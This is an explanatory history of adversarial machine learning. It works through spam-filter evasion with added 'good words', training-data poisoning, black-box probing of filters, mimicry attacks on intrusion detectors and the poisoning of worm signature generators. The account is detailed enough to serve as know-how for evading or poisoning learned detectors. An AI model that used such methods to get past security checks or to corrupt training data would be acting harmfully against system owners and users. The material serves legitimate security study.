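# The History of Adversarial Machine Learning from Spam Filters to Language Models

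## Learned classifiers and the two ways to attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and of how to build systems that withstand such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the field's vocabulary, limits the subject to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. This includes wording an email so that a spam filter lets it through, but not stealing the mail server's password.

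Research on adversarial machine learning began with spam filters in the early 2000s. From about 2006, researchers also studied tampering with a detector's training data and drew up the first classifications of attackers. In 2013 and 2014, two groups independently showed that neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, misclassify inputs after small, calculated changes, and the number of papers rose steeply. Researchers proposed defences over the following years, but stronger attacks defeated many of them. Since the end of 2022, much of the research has been on language models and the ways people get round their safety training.

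Papers on neural networks often date the field to 2014. In their survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli, who had taken part in the earlier work, call this a misconception. They date the field to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published *Adversarial Classification*, a paper on spam. Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Spam is a good place to start because a spam filter is simple enough to work through by hand.

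### A spam filter with five weights

A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to put an input into one of several classes, here spam or legitimate mail. It works on a list of features, which are measurable properties of the input. In a simple spam filter, each feature records whether a certain word is present (1) or absent (0). Such a filter ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish between two messages that contain the same words. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?"

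The classifier gives each feature a weight, a number that raises or lowers the input's score. For example, a hypothetical filter has five features and is trained on 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages that people have already sorted.

| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam messages containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20 | 148 | +2.0 |
| pills | 5 | 100 | +3.0 |
| meeting | 180 | 40 | −1.5 |
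| thesis | 61 | 5 | −2.5 |
| agenda | 100 | 30 | −1.2 |

Each weight is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. "Pills" is 20 times more likely to appear in spam, so its weight is the logarithm of 20, about 3.0. "Meeting" is 4.5 times more likely to appear in legitimate mail, so its weight is about −1.5. To score a message, the filter adds up the weights of the words present and calls the message spam if the sum is above 0. "Free pills" scores 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0.

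The adding has a justification in probability. Dalvi and colleagues worked with the classifier called naive Bayes, whose naive assumption is that, within each class, words turn up independently of one another. The probabilities of the separate words then multiply, and their logarithms add:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum of the words' log-odds

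If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first term on the right is 0. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is also 0. A score of 5.0 therefore means odds of about 148 to 1 that the message is spam. A full naive Bayes filter also adds a term for each listed word that is absent, but the five-word filter leaves these out.

Naive Bayes is a linear classifier. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines a linear classifier by a list of weights and a threshold, and an input is classified as malicious if the weighted sum of its features exceeds the threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly the threshold. This boundary is flat for a linear classifier (a line with two features, a plane with three), but it can bend in complicated ways for a neural network. The example filter checks whether each of five words is present, so it can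 receive only 32 different inputs, of which 15 lie on the spam side of the boundary and 17 on the legitimate side.

### Loss and gradient

Counting words is one way to set weights, but most of the later systems in this history, including neural networks, get their weights by correcting mistakes. This requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. A common choice is the squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the truth, multiplied by itself. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses it in its summary of learning theory.

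Suppose a colleague writes "Are you free for a meeting?" The message scores 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a spam probability of 0.62, so the filter wrongly classifies it as spam. The correct value is 0, so the loss is 0.62 squared, or 0.39. For "free pills", the correct value is 1 and the filter's probability is 0.993, so the loss is close to zero.

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Pardo (2020) explains in the lecture slides *Adversarial Examples* that the gradient gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, provided that the model and the loss are smooth enough to have one. Gradient descent trains the model by taking small steps in the opposite direction. For the colleague's message, the gradient is 0.29 for "free", 0.29 for "meeting" and 0 for the three absent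 words. Subtracting the gradient once from the weights lowers "free" to 1.71 and "meeting" to −1.79, so the message scores just below 0 and gets through the filter. In practice, the program repeats such steps over the whole training set, because a change that helps one message may harm another.

An attacker can use the same calculation, holding the weights fixed and finding how fast the score changes as each feature of the message changes. For a linear filter, these rates are the weights, so adding "thesis" lowers the score by 2.5, more than adding any other single word. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on all the others, so the rates vary with the input, but anyone who has a copy of the network can compute its gradient at a particular input and find which small changes would move the score most.

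### Why an opponent breaks the usual assumption

A filter that merely stored its training messages and their labels would make no mistakes on them and be useless on new mail. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training as test data and report how often the finished classifier labels them correctly. This test accuracy indicates accuracy on future mail only if that mail resembles the test data. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that training data and later data come from the same source, with the same mixture of inputs. The assumption allows a program to reduce its errors on new data by reducing the loss on examples it already has.

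The assumption is weak even without an adversary. Mądry and Kolter note in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* that the data on which people use machine learning are in reality not the data they trained it on. As vocabulary changes and new products appear, a spam filter slowly gets worse. Researchers call this concept drift and have methods for tracking it. Dalvi and colleagues argued that these methods do not solve the problem of an adversary, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. A spammer changes his mail because of the filter, and changes it again once the filter's owner has adapted.

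Average accuracy is also a poor guide when a classifier faces an opponent. A test set weights each kind of message by its frequency, so an error on a very rare message barely affects the score. Biggio and Roli describe the resulting blind spots, regions of the input space where training examples are so sparse that the learning program can assign them to either class with hardly any effect on the training loss. An attacker doesn't have to send messages in their natural proportions, and can send one from a blind spot every time.

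### Evasion and poisoning

An opponent can attack a classifier after training or during it. An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong. The spammer whose message is "free pills" adds a line containing "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda" below the sales pitch. The score falls from 5.0 to 5.0 − 1.5 − 2.5 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the filter delivers the message. The filter has not changed, and the reader can still see what is on sale. If the spammer adds no other good words and leaves "free pills" as it is, he needs all three words, because any two of them leave the score at 1.0 or more.

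Under the filter's assumptions about how words occur, all five words appear together in about one in 11 million ordinary spam messages, so a test set of a few thousand would almost certainly include no such message. But the spammer can put them in every message he sends. After researchers discovered that neural networks fail in a similar way, "adversarial example" became a common name for any input altered to cause a misclassification.

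In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the trained model fails in the way the attacker wants. Many filters retrain on recent mail, so outsiders can add to the training data by sending messages. Suppose an attacker wants a company's legitimate mail to go to the spam folder, and sends the company 200 spam messages that all contain the word "meeting" and otherwise use the listed words as often as ordinary spam does. The recipients correctly mark them as spam. At the next retraining, "meeting" appears in 240 of 1,200 spam messages, or 20%, against 18% of legitimate ones, and its weight rises from −1.5 to +0.1. The score of the message "Are you free for the meeting? Agenda attached" rises from −0.7 to 0.9, and the filter blocks it.

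Here the attacker supplied about 9% of the training set without modifying the filter, and every message was labelled correctly. Barreno and colleagues say the main obstacle to such an attack is getting the messages into the training data. They think attackers could realistically do this in many cases, since filters often train on all the mail available.

In the first example the filter accepts a malicious input, which is a false negative, and in the second it rejects a harmless one, which is a false positive. Poisoning can also cause false negatives, for instance by training a filter to accept a future spam campaign. In 2006, researchers began to draw up fuller classifications of attackers, which separate the kind of error from the timing of the attack. These classifications also distinguish attackers who target one particular message from those for whom any message will do.

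### What the attacker knows

In the evasion example, the spammer could read the table of weights. That was a white-box attack, one with full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A spammer might open an account with the mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. If "free" alone goes to the spam folder and "free thesis" reaches the inbox, he has learned that "thesis" has a negative weight, though not how large it is.

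Lowd and Meek objected that the earlier work of Dalvi and colleagues gave the adversary perfect knowledge of the classifier, which real adversaries rarely have. White-box tests have nevertheless remained standard because they measure the worst case, a practice that comes from security engineering. A defence that survives an attacker who knows everything should survive one who knows less, but a filter that looks safe only because its attackers know little about it may fail if its weights leak.

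Attackers who know nothing about their target are also rare. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for, and so has a fair idea of what kind of data it was trained on and what kind of features it uses. Someone attacking a spam filter, for example, knows that words matter. They can collect similar mail, train a substitute on it, called a surrogate model, and prepare the attack on the surrogate before trying it on the real filter. Attacks between the two extremes are called grey-box attacks.

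### The size of a change

Every classifier gives way if the attacker may change anything. A spammer who deletes his whole message and sends a thesis chapter instead will get past the filter, and sell nothing. So an attack means little without a limit on how far the altered input may depart from the original, and researchers need a way to measure the distance. Three measures recur:

- the number of features changed, written ℓ0;
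- the largest change to any one feature, written ℓ∞;
- the Euclidean length of the change, written ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Adding three words to "free pills" changes three features from 0 to 1. The number of changes is 3, the largest change is 1, and the Euclidean length of the change is √3, or about 1.7. When every feature is 0 or 1, the largest change is 1 however many words the attacker changes, so it can't distinguish small edits from large ones. Work on spam therefore counts the changed words.

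Images are different. In a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, raising every pixel by 1 is invisible. The number of changed pixels is 10,000, the largest change is 1, and the Euclidean length of the change is 100. Raising a single pixel by 100 leaves a visible speck. The Euclidean length is still 100, but the number of changed pixels is 1 and the largest change is 100. A defence that holds under one measure may therefore fail under another, so anyone claiming that a classifier resists "small" changes needs to name the measure.

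None of these numbers measures how much an attacker loses by altering an input. Lowd and Meek let the penalty for a change vary by feature, because removing the product's name from an advertisement hurts sales more than removing most other words. Their simpler version assigns the same penalty to every word added or disguised. In other settings, some changes are ruled out entirely. A virus writer, for example, can add instructions that never run but cannot remove the ones that do the damage.

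Given a measure of how much an input has changed, an attacker can search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, or for the change within a fixed limit that produces the most confident error. Biggio and Roli prefer the fixed limit for judging security, since a real attacker has little reason to stop just past the boundary when going further is no harder. They recommend repeating the attack with larger and larger limits and plotting accuracy against them. Of two classifiers, the one that is more accurate on unmodified data may be the first to collapse as the limit grows.

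## Evading spam filters, 2002 to 2007

The first widely used spam filters searched each message for suspicious words listed by hand. According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), the theory behind the lists was that words such as "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe" appeared only in spam. But they also appeared in legitimate mail, and spammers soon switched to "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

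The alternative was to let a program learn which words indicate spam from mail that people had already sorted. Two groups proposed this at the same conference in 1998. One of the papers, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998), combined naive Bayes with a heavier penalty for losing a real message than for letting an advertisement through. Few people outside research noticed until August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published his essay *A Plan for Spam*. The essay cited neither paper, and Graham joked in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that indignant readers sent him the references. Free filters that learned word statistics, such as SpamBayes and POPFile, soon became popular.

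Supporters of learning filters thought spammers could not easily evade them, because the filters learned new words from new spam and each user's filter learned from that user's own mail. Graham argued in December 2002 that a spammer would need words unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and had no way to find out what they were. The filter developer Jonathan Zdziarski shared this confidence at first, but in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) he wrote that machine learning had degenerated into "a cat and mouse game".

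### Hiding the guilty words

A filter has to find the words in a message before it can count them, and spammers attacked this step first. John Graham-Cumming read a great deal of spam to improve his filter, POPFile, and began to catalogue the tricks he found. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) lists examples such as "V1DE0 T4PE M0RTG4GE", words with a space or an asterisk between the letters, and "millionaire" with an invisible HTML comment in the middle. One spammer cut his text into vertical strips and put each strip in a column of a table. The reader saw normal sentences, but the filter received only fragments such as "bta" and "ipl".

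Graham-Cumming countered many of these in POPFile's parser, the part that turns a message into words. It removed comments, rejoined spaced-out letters and tracked background colours to detect white text on white. Some disguises also made spam easier to detect. Suppose the spammer from the five-word filter example writes "p1lls", and the word appears in 50 of the next 1,000 spam messages and in no legitimate ones. If the filter treats a word it has never seen in legitimate mail as if it had appeared there once, the weight of "p1lls" is the logarithm of 50, about 3.9, compared with 3.0 for "pills".

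The security company Sophos collected 28 million spam messages between July 2003 and April 2004. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, reported that 80% of spam used a trick, but that the share without tricks was growing and the use of HTML comments was declining. He thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their mail easier to spot.

### Finding the innocent words

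The other approach was to leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words the filter counts as legitimate. On the five-word filter, adding "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda" lowers the score of "free pills" from 5.0 to −0.2. But a spammer who cannot see the weights has to find such words some other way.

Many spammers added random dictionary words to their messages, but this mostly failed. When Graham-Cumming tried it on his own filter, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). Most dictionary words are rare in ordinary mail, and because spammers kept adding them, a random word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail.

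He then tested an attacker who could learn which messages got through, and presented the result at a conference at MIT in 2004. He mailed himself the same short spam message about 10,000 times, each time with different random words. Every copy contained a web bug, a remote image that the mail program fetches when someone opens the message, so the sender could tell which copies had reached the inbox. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words from those copies, which gave him a small set of words that would get a spam message past his own filter.

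The words that helped spam get past Graham-Cumming's filter apparently included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". On a mailing list for Python users, Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Peters thought this showed why personal filters were hard to beat, since neither word would have helped spam get past his own. The attack also required sending thousands of messages to each victim, and a user could stop it by turning off remote images.

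Graham-Cumming replied that there was an easier way. He had looked at the uncommon words near his email address on the web, and about 40% of them were "pure ham" (Graham-Cumming, 2004, in *spam classification breaker*), meaning words his filter associated only with legitimate mail. This weakens Graham's argument that spammers could not discover a recipient's private vocabulary, though they would still have had to repeat the search for each person. Peters had occasionally seen spam sent as a reply to something the recipient had posted on a public list, with the original text included. He expected such messages to get past filters but annoy readers too much to sell anything.

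Spammers who used the same word list for every recipient had more success with common English words than with words picked from a dictionary. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took a short spam message that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both caught, and made 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 common words, SpamBayes classified 943 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 100 dictionary words, it classified none as legitimate, although 400 dictionary words got 858 versions through. Neither attack got any messages past CRM114, and common words tended to raise its spam scores. Graham-Cumming noted that critics had objected to the minimal headers on the test messages, because real filters rely heavily on header information.

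In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek worked out how many words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. They trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Maximum entropy also adds up word weights, but chooses them to fit the labels directly instead of counting each word separately. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they put down partly to users' labelling mistakes.

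An attacker who added the most common English words needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through, depending on the filter and the source of the list. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the best lists of these, it took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek built those lists from public collections of news, internet posts and spam, without sending any messages to either filter.

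A message could get past POPFile by repeating one common word, because POPFile, unlike most filters, counted every repetition of a word within a message. Guillion and Graham-Cumming demonstrated this in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006). They took a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had correctly classified with a spam probability of 0.9998 and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In this user's mail "one" was almost neutral, with probabilities of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam. Each "one" lowered the score by the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, about 0.143. The score fell from about +8.7 to about −134, and POPFile delivered the message. By the same arithmetic, 61 repetitions would have been enough.

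Guillion and Graham-Cumming found that between 50% and 80% of the most common words in the POPFile databases they examined leaned towards legitimate mail, so a spammer could choose a word to repeat almost at random. An easy remedy was to limit how many times a word counts in one message. Without that limit, users who corrected POPFile's mistake made the problem worse by teaching the filter that a word such as "one" was a sign of spam, which is a form of poisoning.

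### Treating the spammer as a player

Filter developers mostly reacted to spammers' tricks after they appeared. Dalvi and colleagues tried to calculate the next trick and prepare the filter for it. They modeled filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and costs.

In their experiments the classifier earned 1 point for each message it labelled correctly and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment. The adversary earned 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost points for every change. If he lost 1 point for each added word, he could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The general model also penalized the classifier for measuring features, as when an investigator has to pay for information, but reading the words of an email takes almost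 no effort, so the spam experiments did not test this part.

The game has three steps. The classifier's owner trains a naive Bayes filter on mail the adversary has not altered. For each spam message, the adversary then finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that makes the filter accept it, and makes those changes if the penalty is less than the 20 points he would gain. Finally, the owner builds a new filter, assuming the adversary has done exactly this.

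Lowering a message's score by enough with the least change is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items with different values and weights to get the most value into a bag of limited capacity. Take a message whose only listed word is "pills", which scores 3.0 on the five-word filter, and suppose the spammer wants to add as few letters as possible. "Thesis" and "meeting" have the largest effects, and together they lower the score by 4.0 with 13 letters. "Thesis" and "agenda" lower it by 3.7, which is still enough, with 12. "Meeting" and "agenda" lower it by only 2.7, which is too little. The spammer can check every combination of three words, but thousands of words have far too many combinations. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log-odds to whole steps and built up a table of the smallest change that achieves each total reduction, a standard technique for knapsack problems.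 If only the number of added words matters, the spammer doesn't need a table and can add words in order, starting with the most legitimate.

The old filter gives a message that contains "pills", "thesis" and "agenda" a score of −0.7 and accepts it. Under the filter's word statistics, which also count absent words, this combination occurs in about 1 in 41,000 legitimate messages and 1 in 82,000 ordinary spam messages. But a spammer trying to add as few letters as possible would add "thesis" and "agenda" to every message that contains only "pills", and the missing word to those that already contain one of the two. These messages make up about 8% of his spam. The new filter takes them into account, so if spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the odds that the message is spam are about 3,300 to 1. In general, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary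 would have changed into the one it received.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The figures are based on a 10-point penalty for blocking a legitimate message.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
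| Adds up to 200 letters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes, while the adversary-aware filter missed about as many as naive Bayes had missed before the attack. Replacing words with synonyms was less effective against naive Bayes but harder to defend against. The adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate messages in the two tests with added text and one in the synonym test, compared with two for naive Bayes. It could treat an undisguised message that looked a little like spam as probably legitimate, since a spammer would have disguised it.

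These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the adversary knows every weight in the original filter but doesn't know that the owner has prepared for him. He also always picks the lowest-cost disguise, so the test covered only the behaviour the filter was designed to counter. A spammer who added a few extra words for safety might have done better. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that the players would probably not know each other's costs in practice, but thought they could make rough guesses. Lowd and Meek doubted that the method would work against adversaries with imperfect knowledge who keep trying.

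When the game continued for more rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. In each round, the adversary trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and added the words that the model rated most legitimate to its spam. Once these words became common in spam, the next model no longer rated them as legitimate, so the adversary dropped them. They then looked legitimate again, and the adversary went back to them. In the word-adding game, the filter's average score alternated between two values. Dalvi and colleagues did not try to calculate a stable pair of strategies in general, because the number of possible filters and disguises is enormous. Later researchers chose simpler games in which they could calculate one.

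### Learning about a filter from its answers

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker can read the filter's weights. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and he can send test messages to see whether they get through. He tries to find, in a reasonable number of tests, an accepted message that differs as little as possible from the advertisement he wants to send. This doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

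Their method starts with a sign witness, their term for a pair of messages that differ in one feature and get opposite labels. The spammer can find one by changing his blocked message into the accepted one a word at a time. On the five-word filter, "free pills" scores 5.0. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3.5, and adding "thesis" lowers it to 1.0, but the filter still blocks the message. When he adds "agenda", the score falls to −0.2 and the message gets through. The last two messages differ only in "agenda", so they are a sign witness for that word.

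A linear filter has little protection if its features can take any value, like the amount of a payment. The attacker measures how far he has to push each feature to change the label, which gives him the features' relative weights. He then changes only the feature with the most effect for its cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets him as close as he likes to the lowest-cost disguise with a manageable number of tests.

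Words are harder because they are either present or absent, and a small weight may never change the label by itself. Lowd and Meek proved that it can be computationally intractable even to determine whether a given word has a sign witness, a pair of messages that differ only in that word and get different labels. But they gave a simple procedure that finds a good disguise without learning all the weights. It starts from the accepted message and repeatedly undoes unnecessary changes and replaces any two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

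For example, the spammer wants to send "free pills" and starts from an accepted message containing "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda". Putting back "free" and "pills" leaves the score at −0.2, which the filter still accepts, so he keeps both. If he removes any of the three good words, the filter blocks the message. He then tries swaps and finds that he can drop "meeting" and "agenda" if he misspells "pills" so that the filter doesn't recognise it. The filter then recognises only "free" and "thesis", which score −0.5. He now needs two changes to the original spam instead of three, and no single change would be enough.

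When the procedure stops, the disguise has at most twice as many changes as the best one. If another disguise had fewer than half as many, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the current disguise combined, and the procedure would already have replaced those two with it. The guarantee holds only if every change is equally undesirable to the spammer.

Lowd and Meek tested the procedure on the filters trained from Hotmail messages, running it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise took 23 word changes and 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 tests against maximum entropy. Half of the disguises were within about 17% of the smallest possible number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced the tests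 to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. These figures exclude runs in which the procedure never found a sign witness, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually find one by starting from a different pair of messages.

### Good words and retraining

An attacker who needs hundreds of thousands of test messages to get one advertisement through would rather have a list of words that works for all his advertisements. Lowd and Meek found such lists by starting with a message that the filter only just blocks. Any word that gets this message delivered when added to it is a good word. To find the strongest good words, the attacker adds a word typical of spam to the message and tests which good words still get it through. Repeating this with different spam words narrows the list further. The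 table shows how many good words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no tests | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both blocked legitimate mail at the same rate. But it relied more on a few words with very large weights. The word it weighted most strongly toward legitimate mail could cancel 63% of the amount by which a typical blocked message's score exceeded the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words to evade it, but it was still easier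 to beat than naive Bayes. They expected that even smaller weights would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

Whether 60,000 tests are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer who wanted to send 10 million messages past the same filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter protecting 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming advised giving spammers no feedback, by blocking web bugs and suppressing delivery errors. This doesn't help a large provider much, because spammers can open accounts there. Deliberately adding random errors to the filter's answers doesn't help much either, because an attacker can send each test several times and the errors make the filter worse.

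The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the set to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and 99.9%. Afterwards the filters caught about as much spam as before the attacks, and sometimes slightly more. But the attacker kept using the same word list. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that filter owners could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They did not test a spammer who looked for new words after each round of retraining, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game, where the two players kept adapting to each other without settling on a strategy.

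### Text inside pictures

A spammer could also avoid word statistics by sending no words. Graham-Cumming's catalogue from January 2003 already included a message containing only pictures with a link. The five-word filter would give it a score of 0 and deliver it. POPFile could partly counter this because it treated the web addresses in the HTML code as words.

Image spam became common around 2006. Much of it advertised cheap shares, which readers could buy knowing only the company's name, so the message did not need a link that a filter could check. Developers responded by using optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from the images, then passed it to their existing filters.

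Spammers then added speckles, stray lines, coloured backgrounds and crooked letters to their pictures. People could still read the text, but OCR programs of the time had to separate the letters from the background and from one another before recognising them, and a line through a word often prevented this. The word filter then received garbled text or none. The noise also differed from copy to copy, so filters could not block known spam pictures by matching exact fingerprints. Websites used much the same noise for the opposite purpose in CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors had to type to show they were human.

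## Poisoning detectors that keep learning

Frequent retraining protects a spam filter against good-word attacks but also exposes it to poisoning. Programs that guard networks by learning what ordinary traffic looks like are exposed too, since anyone who can send traffic can add to the training data. Until around 2006, researchers mostly tried to get past such detectors without changing them. Then they began to poison the training data.

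### Imitating normal behaviour

Many intrusion detectors recognise an attack by its signature, a known pattern such as a particular string of bytes, so they miss attacks nobody has seen before. An anomaly detector instead builds a profile of normal activity and raises an alarm when something departs from it. One such detector, pH, monitored a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or sending data. During a learning phase, pH recorded every sequence of six consecutive calls in a database. Afterwards, it treated any sequence missing from the database as suspicious and slowed the program down.

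An attacker who has taken over a program can evade pH by imitating the program's normal system calls. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, pointed out that he can insert any number of other calls between the ones he needs. Almost any call can serve as harmless padding if he gives it an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that doesn't exist, because pH ignored both the arguments and the results of calls.

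Wagner and Soto turned the search for an undetected version of an attack into a standard computer science problem. They built one finite-state machine that accepts every sequence of system calls pH classifies as normal, and another that accepts every padded version of the attack. Any sequence that both machines accept is an attack pH does not detect. Their program searched for such a sequence in less than a second.

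Wagner and Soto trained the detector pH on a file server by running hundreds of large downloads over two days, then took a published attack on that server. Padding the attack with extra calls could not get it past pH, because three of its calls never occurred in normal use. So they changed the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command window. Their search then found a sequence of more than 130 calls, only eight of which were needed for the attack, and every run of six consecutive calls was in pH's database. They checked the sequence with detection software but did not build a working exploit from it.

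Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, used a similar approach against PAYL, a detector that counted how often each byte value appears in normal packets. Attack code usually stands out because web requests consist mostly of printable characters and attack code does not. Fogla and colleagues replaced the most frequent byte in the attack with the most frequent byte in normal traffic, the next most frequent with the next, and so on. They then padded the packet until its byte frequencies matched those of normal traffic, and included a short routine to reverse the substitution on arrival.

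Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, more than 4.3 million packets, and let the attacker see only the next day's traffic. The attacker needed between 8 and 40 packets to estimate the profile well enough. Even when PAYL was so sensitive that it flagged 10% of normal packets, five packets of 730 bytes got the attack through. As a countermeasure, they suggested counting pairs of bytes separated by a randomly chosen gap, so that the attacker would not know which frequencies to match.

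### Misleading the worm detectors

Both attacks had to fit the existing profile. If a detector builds its rules from the attacker's own traffic, the attacker can influence the rules instead. Automatic defences against worms built their rules this way. Worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine through a security flaw.

Analysts could not write signatures fast enough to stop a quickly spreading worm. Polygraph, a research system from 2005, generated them automatically by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of ordinary traffic. It could handle worms that re-encrypt themselves to make every copy look different, because a few bytes must stay the same for the attack to work. Polygraph's simplest signature listed all the byte strings that appeared in every suspicious sample, and blocked any traffic that contained all of them.

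In 2006, three of Polygraph's designers, Newsome, Karp and Song, showed in *Paragraph* how to defeat the system. In their main attack, a worm's author adds 400 meaningless strings to every copy, and all 400 enter Polygraph's signature. The author then leaves one out, so new copies no longer match. Each time Polygraph catches a new copy and corrects the signature, the worm drops another string. They simulated a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 monitored addresses, and assumed that each corrected signature reached everyone instantly. Without the extra strings, the worm infected 4,990 machines before Polygraph had the five samples it needed. With them, it infected 330,000.

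This version of the worm has to find out when the signature changes. A simpler one includes each of α strings with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of the strings have turned up in every sample by chance, so they are in the signature. A new copy of the worm contains all of them with probability p raised to the power αpˢ, and the signature misses the rest:

share of copies missed = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

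With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the signature misses 85% of copies after 10 samples and still misses 52% after 200.

Every sample in these attacks was a real worm with the correct label. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked the labelling. Polygraph relied on a cruder detector to fill its suspicious pool, such as a honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate visitors, where all incoming traffic counts as suspicious. Perdisci and colleagues had each copy of the worm also send a harmless message that resembled it, so that both went into the pool. Polygraph's designers had reported that it tolerated a pool containing 80% noise. The attack made its signatures useless with 50%, or one fake message per worm, although the test used the attackers' own version of Polygraph because the original code was not public.

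One of their tricks targeted another kind of Polygraph signature, which used naive Bayes and so treated each string as independent evidence. About 12% of ordinary web requests in their sample contained the string "Firefox/0.10.1". They cut it into six overlapping pieces of nine characters and scattered these through the fake messages. The signature then counted each piece as separate evidence of a worm, although any request with the full string contains all six. Such requests could score higher than the worm, in which case no threshold would block the worm without also blocking them.

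Newsome and colleagues proposed filtering out the fake messages by running each suspicious sample on a specially monitored machine to check whether it really takes control of a program. This is slow, but only the training samples need it. It does not help against meaningless strings inside real worms. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation* (2008), a conference talk, gave lower bounds on how quickly any algorithm that extracts patterns in this way can reach a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

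### A dictionary in the inbox

Two years after the worm papers, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley tried poisoning SpamBayes, the free filter that Wittel and Wu had attacked with common words. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) describes their attempt to make it block legitimate mail. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of his messages but not the headers, and that the filter's owner would label every one of them as spam.

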